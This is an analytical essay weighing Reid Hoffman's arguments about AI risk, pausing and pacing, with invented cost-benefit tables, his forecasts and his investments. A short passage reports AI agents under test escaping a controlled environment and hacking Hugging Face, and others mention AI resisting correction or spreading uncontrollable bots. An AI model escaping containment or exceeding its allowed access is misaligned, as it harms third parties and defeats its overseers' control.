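His comments on the Biden administration seem to conflict. On 27 January, Liedtke (2025), in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, asked whether it was time to ease up on that administration's rigorous regulation of technology, and he answered, "I do." Three days later he praised Biden's executive order on AI as "very well developed and handled". He may have meant that the order was good and the wider approach to technology was too strict, but he did not reconcile the two comments.

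### What the car example proves

Hoffman used cars to argue against the pause in 2023 and again in *Superagency*. He told the CogX audience, in remarks quoted by Business Insider, that the first car makers knew nothing of seat belts or crumple zones, and that if society had refused to drive until it had them, everyone would have arrived "in horses and carriages". He meant the example to show that people learn what makes a technology safe by using it, and that if they wait for safety first, they will get neither the technology nor the safety. *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to 'fumble the future'* (Sternlicht, December 2023) described him as treating AI's risks as mere speed bumps.

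The example supports part of this. Engineers learned a great deal from real crashes, and some manufacturers had commercial reasons to apply those lessons. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026), an essay comparing the two industries, notes that Volvo wanted to sell its cars as safe.

But known fixes were slow to reach drivers. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and states only began to make people wear them in the 1980s. Engineers showed in the 1950s that airbags could work, but the United States did not require them in all new passenger cars until 1998. The essay says manufacturers argued at every step that the requirement was premature and would kill innovation. Hoffman conceded some of this at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that the industry resisted seat belts and that the government was right to insist. So even on his own account, iterative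 deployment made cars safer partly because someone outside the industry could force manufacturers to act on what they had learned.

The comparison also depends on the kind of faults cars have. A badly designed car kills a few people at a time, the deaths are visible, and the maker can recall it or change the next model. Iterative deployment works when faults show up while the damage is still small and someone can repair them. Neither condition would hold for an AI system that behaved well until it had enough power to resist correction, or for one that helped a terrorist start an unstoppable pandemic.

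Hoffman's exceptions follow this logic. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers should be cautious about publishing model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, because others could adapt the models to give advice on making anthrax. He did not want such models "running around", and no developer can recall copies once they have spread. His alarm in 2023 about a self-changing bot at large had a similar basis. So he accepts that some models are too dangerous to release and learn from, but he hasn't explained how to tell in advance whether a new frontier model is one of them.

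Hoffman's appeal to iterative deployment is also an incomplete argument against the 2023 letter, because iterative deployment is about releasing models, while the letter asked for a six-month pause in training new ones. Companies could have kept selling GPT-4, studying its faults and building medical assistants with it during that time. The pause would have given developers more time to learn from one model before building the next. Hoffman can still object that competitors would catch up or that newer models would be safer, but he would need separate evidence for those claims.

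Hoffman's historical examples support his case less than they seem to. The introduction to *Superagency* lists the printing press, the power loom, the telephone, the camera and the car, all of which people feared and later accepted. Such a list can only include technologies that humanity survived. The introduction also expresses hope that AI will reduce the threats of nuclear war and climate change, both of which came from earlier technologies. Hoffman himself says that nearly a century of religious war followed the printing press, which he presents as a warning to manage transitions better. But because society recovered from those wars, the press still counts as a success in his argument, which shows how much harm the argument allows for.

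### When is delay worth its cost?

Hoffman is right that delay can cost lives, but that is only half of the comparison. Delay is worth its cost when:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × size of the loss > benefits forgone

Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying frontier AI by a year would mean losing a million lives it would have saved, and that a year of extra safety work would remove one hundredth of whatever risk there is.

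| Invented case | Chance of catastrophe | Deaths if it happens | Lives saved by delay, on average | Lives lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, extinction | 10%, falling to 9.9% | 8 billion | 8 million | 1 million |
| Low risk, extinction | 0.01%, falling to 0.0099% | 8 billion | 8,000 | 1 million |
| High risk, recoverable disaster | 10%, falling to 9.9% | 10 million | 10,000 | 1 million |

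Delay is clearly worthwhile in the first case and a mistake in the other two. The second case differs from the first only in probability, and the third differs from the first only in the size of the loss. With 8 billion lives at stake, the delay saves as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so anyone who counts those lives would accept delay for an even smaller reduction. But the survivors of a recoverable disaster can rebuild and fix the fault, as Hoffman's method requires.

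He has two replies that could change the result. The first is that delay might raise the chance of catastrophe if careful laboratories stopped and careless ones took the lead. The size of the loss would then be a reason not to delay. If this effect added 0.05 percentage points of risk, delay would save 4 million lives on average instead of 8 million, which is still more than the 1 million lives that would be lost because of it. If it added more than 0.1 points, delay would make extinction more likely. The second reply, from a 2025 interview clip titled *The only defense against existential risk is AI*, is that humanity already faces existential risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. If AI would reduce those risks, delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. So Hoffman's conclusion could be correct even if AI is very dangerous, but only if these effects are large, and he gave no figures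 for them.

He also did not give a probability of catastrophe in any of these statements. He came closest in the January 2025 interview with Liedtke, who asked about Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer who sees the technology as a threat to humanity. Hoffman said he compared many risks with driving to the airport and did not worry much about those at "the automobile-level of percentage." If someone told him a risk could be existential, he said, that was a reason to put more energy into steering carefully.

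The first half of the answer works only if the risk is that small. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the drive carries a one-in-a-million chance of death. An equal chance of human extinction would mean 8,000 deaths on average, far fewer than the million lives lost to delay in the table. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes much higher. Ten per cent is 100,000 times the invented risk of the drive. Those estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and Hoffman is entitled to reject them, but he would need to say why. In the second half of his answer, he accepts that an existential risk calls for more care but doesn't say whether that could include slowing down.

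His forecasts were mostly about products. In May 2023 he predicted that personal AI assistants could perform "informational tasks" within two to five years. In January 2025 he expected that by the end of that year, a software engineer who did not use several AI assistants would be poorly equipped.

He was much vaguer about more powerful systems. He called AGI "a little bit of a Rorschach test" and said definitions of it roughly described an AI that could act at a human level across a wide range of tasks, but he gave no date for it. He told Liedtke that "some version of superintelligence" already existed, but said three days later that it was "not at all clear" that AI would ever reach superintelligence. He was presumably using the word first for systems that already beat people at some tasks, and then for the far more capable machines that doomers fear. Only the second kind matters for existential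 risk, and he seems to have doubted that it would ever exist as much as he doubted that it would be dangerous.

### Power and self-interest

Other critics worried less about extinction than about who would control AI and profit from it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that innovation tends to concentrate wealth unless political institutions protect the public. Rotenberg asked what institutions Hoffman would create.

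Hoffman replied that concentrated wealth was older than industry, and that technology made for billions of people tends to reach them on equal terms. He said the head of Apple uses the same iPhone as an Uber driver. He also recommended partnerships between governments and companies, with auditors to check what AI developers do and report to the government on request. The audits are a serious suggestion. The iPhone comparison is weaker, because owning the same phone as the head of Apple doesn't give a driver the same control over the company. Hoffman's answer was mainly about access to technology, although Rotenberg had asked about power.

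The technology investor Esther Dyson told Hoffman at the same event that the real problem was predatory business models, which AI would allow to grow exponentially. He agreed that adding "superpowers to bad things" was a challenge, citing the use of AI to get more people to smoke. He wanted to regulate particular uses, banning the worst and requiring warning labels for others, and said he would not slow AI development because of them. That approach could work against a tobacco company, but it would do less about an AI developer whose business depended on keeping people hooked on its chatbot.

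In the introduction to *Superagency*, Hoffman lists his roles at Microsoft, Inflection and Greylock, and his donations to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. He also mentions his time on OpenAI's board, but dates it from 2019, a year late. He then raises the objection that these ties give him a lasting incentive to exaggerate AI's benefits and play down its dangers. He replies that he invests because he believes AI can do great good, that he has seen its progress up close, and that he wants to catch problems so that it succeeds.

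This is a fair defence of his sincerity, and his $10 million for AI ethics in 2017 supports it. But the defence doesn't address bias, which can affect sincere people too. The same introduction says that groups are good at "rationalizing self-interest in the name of the greater good", and Hoffman had been quick to suspect that motive in people who wanted a pause.

He was also too quick to dismiss critics who lacked his experience. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that academics generally don't understand the scale of modern AI, and that those who find it frightening don't understand how to manage it. That may be true of some, but the signers of the extinction statement included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were building AI at that scale.

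## Did Hoffman's view of AI risk change in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By the end of the month, more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies had signed a letter saying society "may need the option to buy time". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

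On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, in which developers would keep working but leave more time between major advances to test each new model properly. He warned that AI models might otherwise spread "persistent bots" around the internet that would be almost impossible to control. Musk and Altman soon endorsed the idea, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access OpenAI's employees have.

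Hoffman responded four days later. He described the danger more gravely than he had in 2025, but his case against stopping was much the same.

### "Genuine existential risk"

In January 2025, Hoffman said only that a risk that could be existential deserved more careful steering. By September 2026, he was stating the risk as a fact, writing in *AI for All Americans* (Hoffman, 2026) that AI carries "genuine existential risk" and that the problem is "genuinely complicated". He also described the experts debating safety evaluations, government oversight and international cooperation as acting in good faith, which is kinder than what he said about supporters of the 2023 pause letter.

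Hoffman put no probability on the risk, although others did that month. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building advanced AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with the warning and estimated the danger at above 10%, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026).

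Hoffman mentioned resignations at both OpenAI and Anthropic to make a point about public trust. He argued that if the people building AI say it threatens jobs and lives, they can't ask the public to welcome it "on faith". That argument holds whether or not the warnings are right, so it doesn't show how far Hoffman believes them.

Hoffman called Amodei's plan "a serious attempt to reconcile technological leadership with safety" and Altman's agreement a step in the right direction. But he complained that even a workable deal on pace would leave open how AI's benefits reach ordinary Americans. If companies and governments can negotiate when AI is "safe enough to advance", he wrote, they can also negotiate how it will improve people's lives. The phrase "safe enough to advance" implies that progress at the frontier might have to wait for a safety condition, an idea he had resisted in 2023.

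Hoffman's own proposal is a "dual mandate" for the country to spread prosperity widely and keep America's lead in AI. He made safety a condition on both goals, writing that the country must pursue them while keeping Americans safe. Read literally, that puts safety first, because the country would have to limit either goal where it conflicted with safety. But he judged a moratorium mainly by how it would affect America's lead.

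In the essay, Hoffman contrasts this mandate with the views of two camps. One is extreme accelerationists, who he wrote think speed is a form of safety because whoever builds the most capable systems will set the rules. He objected that they "rarely volunteer to open their own checkbook" for the workers who lose out. His tone had shifted since 2023, when he accepted the label "accelerationist", but his objection was about who pays for the transition, not the danger of the technology.

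Extreme decelerationists want to stop all development until people understand what they are building. Hoffman replied that this would need a degree of global cooperation found only in "a more utopian world", and that if well-intentioned developers stopped, power would pass to bad actors and hostile nations such as China. He had made nearly the same argument against the six-month pause.

The argument also counts against pacing, though less heavily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American laboratories are eight months ahead of a rival that normally advances as fast as they do. Their lead would last eight months if they stopped and the rival didn't, and sixteen if they worked at half speed. So Hoffman can consistently prefer pacing to a moratorium, but with a long enough slowdown America would lose the lead that he made half of his mandate. Amodei's plan is meant to address this by having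 governments coordinate their safety requirements, but that also requires some of the cooperation that Hoffman called utopian.

### The terms for data centres

Hoffman's main example of how the mandate would work was data centres. He criticised accelerationists for denying that data centres contributed to rising electricity costs, when the centres had pushed costs up 20% in places like New Jersey.

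He had made that claim himself five months earlier. In an interview that aired on 13 April, he said that rising electricity costs had "no correlation with the data centers", according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026). He may have meant national prices in April and particular states in September, but he did not limit the April remark in that way. The clearest reversal in his 2026 statements was about electricity bills.

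He had also been scathing about local opposition. In "AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage", an undated episode of the podcast *Masters of Scale*, he called Senator Bernie Sanders' resistance to data centres "stupid thinking" that would hand the economic benefit to Canada. In the essay, he still thought that blocking a project would only move the computing elsewhere, but he now wrote that people are right to reject a deal that combines a thirty-year tax break, a secrecy agreement and a bill for new power lines.

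The communities that will live beside a data centre should decide whether it gets built, he argued, and local governments should negotiate the terms in public. He gave details in an interview with the Washington Post, which the Russian news agency Prime summarised in ПРАЙМ's *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026). He wanted companies to make legally binding promises to residents:

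- lower electricity bills
- guaranteed jobs
- investment in roads and other infrastructure
- tax relief
- protection of water and air, and from noise

He also suggested free AI assistants to help Americans with health, education and legal questions, and wider use of AI in public services.

These terms are specific enough for a town council to use, and they address a fair complaint about who pays for AI. They would do nothing about existential risk, because cheaper power for local residents doesn't make a model safer. In the same interview, Hoffman acknowledged that people could use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but said it could also strengthen cyber defences and speed up vaccines. His reply addresses misuse by people, but not the loss of control that Amodei was worried about after the Hugging Face break-in.

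### The "cyber hurricane"

Hoffman worried most about cyberattacks when he spoke at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco on 7 December. "Next year is going to be a cyber hurricane," he said, adding that it had already started. His example was an attack in October that heated supermarket refrigerators across France. He thought Iran was probably behind it and had used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with their safety limits removed. France blames a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*).

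The interviewer asked whether AI's skill at mathematics meant that engineers would have to rewrite the encryption that protects the internet. Hoffman said the chance "that we need to rewrite the internet" was "above 0%". He said engineers would have to upgrade the underlying algorithms regularly, not just replace the secret keys that lock and unlock data. He expected the encryption built into chips to be the slowest part to fix.

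Hoffman proposed putting more computing power and effort into defence, and he opposed stopping all AI development on cyber. He also rejected the hope that slowing down now would let people predict the future perfectly. "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities," he said. When the interviewer asked about 2029, he said it would be "chaotic".

The remark about prediction misses the main purpose of pacing. Amodei wanted time to test models that developers had already built, which doesn't require predicting what 2029 will be like. A slower pace would give evaluators more weeks with each model before the next one arrived.

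Hoffman's point about chips even gives a reason to slow down. Suppose replacing vulnerable hardware takes five years, and in two years attackers will have an AI that can break into it. People are then exposed for three years. If slowing down delays the attackers' AI by a year and doesn't delay the new chips, the exposure falls to two years.

The French attack shows how this could fail. If attackers are using open-weight models from developers who ignore the slowdown, the exposure stays at three years, and defenders may have to wait longer for better tools. Slowing the leading laboratories would also slow the models that attackers use to the extent that open-weight developers copy the leaders. Hoffman's case for putting more computing power into defence is strongest if they don't.

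### Can he praise pacing and oppose slowing down?

Hoffman's own words were narrower than Lichtenberg's summary that he "still doesn't want anyone to slow down", which seems to contradict his praise for Amodei in September. Hoffman denied that slowing down brings perfect prediction, and he opposed stopping all AI work on cyber. Amodei had proposed neither a halt nor a way to predict the future. On this reading, Hoffman accepts that developers should test frontier models more carefully and take longer between them, and rejects only a full stop and the false confidence that might come with it. That matches the essay, in which he also rejected both extremes.

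The reason Hoffman gave in December conflicts with Amodei's plan. If slowing down teaches people nothing useful about what is coming, that is true of a modest slowdown as well as a complete one, and pacing is by definition a slowdown. Hoffman could have told the San Francisco audience that he supported pacing and opposed a moratorium, a distinction he had drawn in writing less than three months earlier. In the remarks that Lichtenberg reported, he spoke against slowing down in general.

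The two statements don't contradict each other outright, but a laboratory deciding whether to delay its next model would find some reason to wait in the September essay and reasons to carry on in the December remarks. Perhaps Hoffman likes the parts of Amodei's plan that bring in outside evaluators and is much less keen on the part that takes time. That would explain both statements, though it is a guess.

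### His record as a forecaster

Since so much of Hoffman's argument in December was about prediction, his own record is relevant. Three of his forecasts came with a deadline.

| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Personal AI assistants could perform "informational tasks" | Two to five years, so between May 2025 and May 2028 | Correct, early in the period |
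| January 2025 | A software engineer who did not use several AI assistants would be poorly equipped | End of 2025 | Broadly correct, though "poorly equipped" is a matter of opinion |
| December 2026 | "Next year is going to be a cyber hurricane" | End of 2027 | Not yet due, and no measure of success |

The 2023 forecast was easy, because GPT-4 could already answer questions and summarise documents. The 2025 forecast was bolder and has held up well. By June 2026, AI coding tools had become so valuable that, within days of listing its shares, SpaceX announced it was buying one, Cursor. The purchase shows demand for such tools, but not that engineers needed several of them.

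Hoffman's "cyber hurricane" prediction has a deadline but is too vague to score. Cyberattacks will certainly happen in 2027, and he didn't say how many attacks or how much damage would distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary bad year. He also said it had already started, so almost any outcome would fit the prediction.

Several other statements are even vaguer. "Above 0%" covers everything from a one-in-a-million chance to a certainty, so no outcome could prove it wrong. "Chaotic" could describe almost any year. At the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2025, Hoffman expected a change involving coding assistants to reach all professionals in "a small-n number of years", which sets no date. In the essay he called the next 36 months crucial, which is a judgment of importance, not a forecast. When the host of Conversations with Tyler asked in 2023 whether AI agents would earn money on their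 own, Hoffman began by saying it depended on the meaning of "autonomous".

Hoffman has been right about how people would use AI products, a subject he knows well as an investor. Neither of the two forecasts whose dates have passed involved a disaster or a loss of control, so getting them right is weak evidence about his judgment of existential risk.

### What he owned, and what he said about the companies

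Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'* that Hoffman was an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026, but did not give the size of either holding. Hoffman was still a partner at Greylock in December. He had also co-founded two AI companies, Inflection and the drug-discovery startup Manas AI.

Hoffman was about to leave Microsoft's board. In June he said he wanted to return to "founder mode" at Manas, according to Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026). But Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026) specified that he would stay a director until that year's annual meeting, which was on 8 December according to *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by the shareholder group Investor Advocates for Social Justice. In October, Bishop's *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (2026)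 confirmed that Hoffman was due to leave in December. He was therefore still a Microsoft director when he published the September essay and when he spoke in San Francisco the day before the meeting.

In a June episode of the Masters of Scale podcast, *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, Hoffman listed "facilitating conversations of trust between OpenAI and Microsoft" among the highlights of his time as a director. Altman had privately said much the same in 2022.

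These interests give him financial reasons both to support and to oppose pacing. Slower releases could cost OpenAI and Anthropic sales, but common safety requirements could also protect them from newcomers that can't afford to comply. More spending on AI for cyber defence would benefit companies that sell AI and computing power, including those two and Microsoft. These interests don't show why he holds his views, but they are relevant when he praises a plan from the heads of two companies in which he has a stake.

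In the same podcast, Hoffman said of Anthropic and OpenAI that there was "a lot of room for both of them to win". He thought Anthropic was strong in code and expanding into design and legal work. He compared ChatGPT to the front end of a consumer search engine, and said people talked too little about Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

He called xAI "a complete train wreck" at building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI products run on. xAI competes with both of his investments, and its founder, Musk, had sued him. But there was evidence for his criticism. All 11 of Musk's co-founders had left xAI by May 2026, and critics had long said its Grok models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

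Hoffman went too far when he added that SpaceX "isn't an AI company". SpaceX had merged with xAI in February, so it owned a developer of large models, though a troubled one. He had a better case when he compared SpaceX's computing business to CoreWeave, since both rent out AI hardware. In disparaging SpaceX, he was criticizing a supplier of Anthropic, a company he had invested in.

Hoffman also defended Anthropic against the US government. On 11 June an export control order suspended all foreign nationals' access to the company's Fable and Mythos models, after Amazon's chief executive warned about a way around Fable's safeguards. Hoffman accepted that there might be a legitimate cybersecurity reason, but he called the approach "autocratic willy-nilly" because he could see no principle or predictable rule behind it. He was most troubled that the government had penalised Anthropic and not OpenAI.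 He had invested in both, so he was not simply favouring one holding over the other. His complaint also suggests judging the government safety requirements in Amodei's plan by whether they would apply to every frontier developer in the same way.
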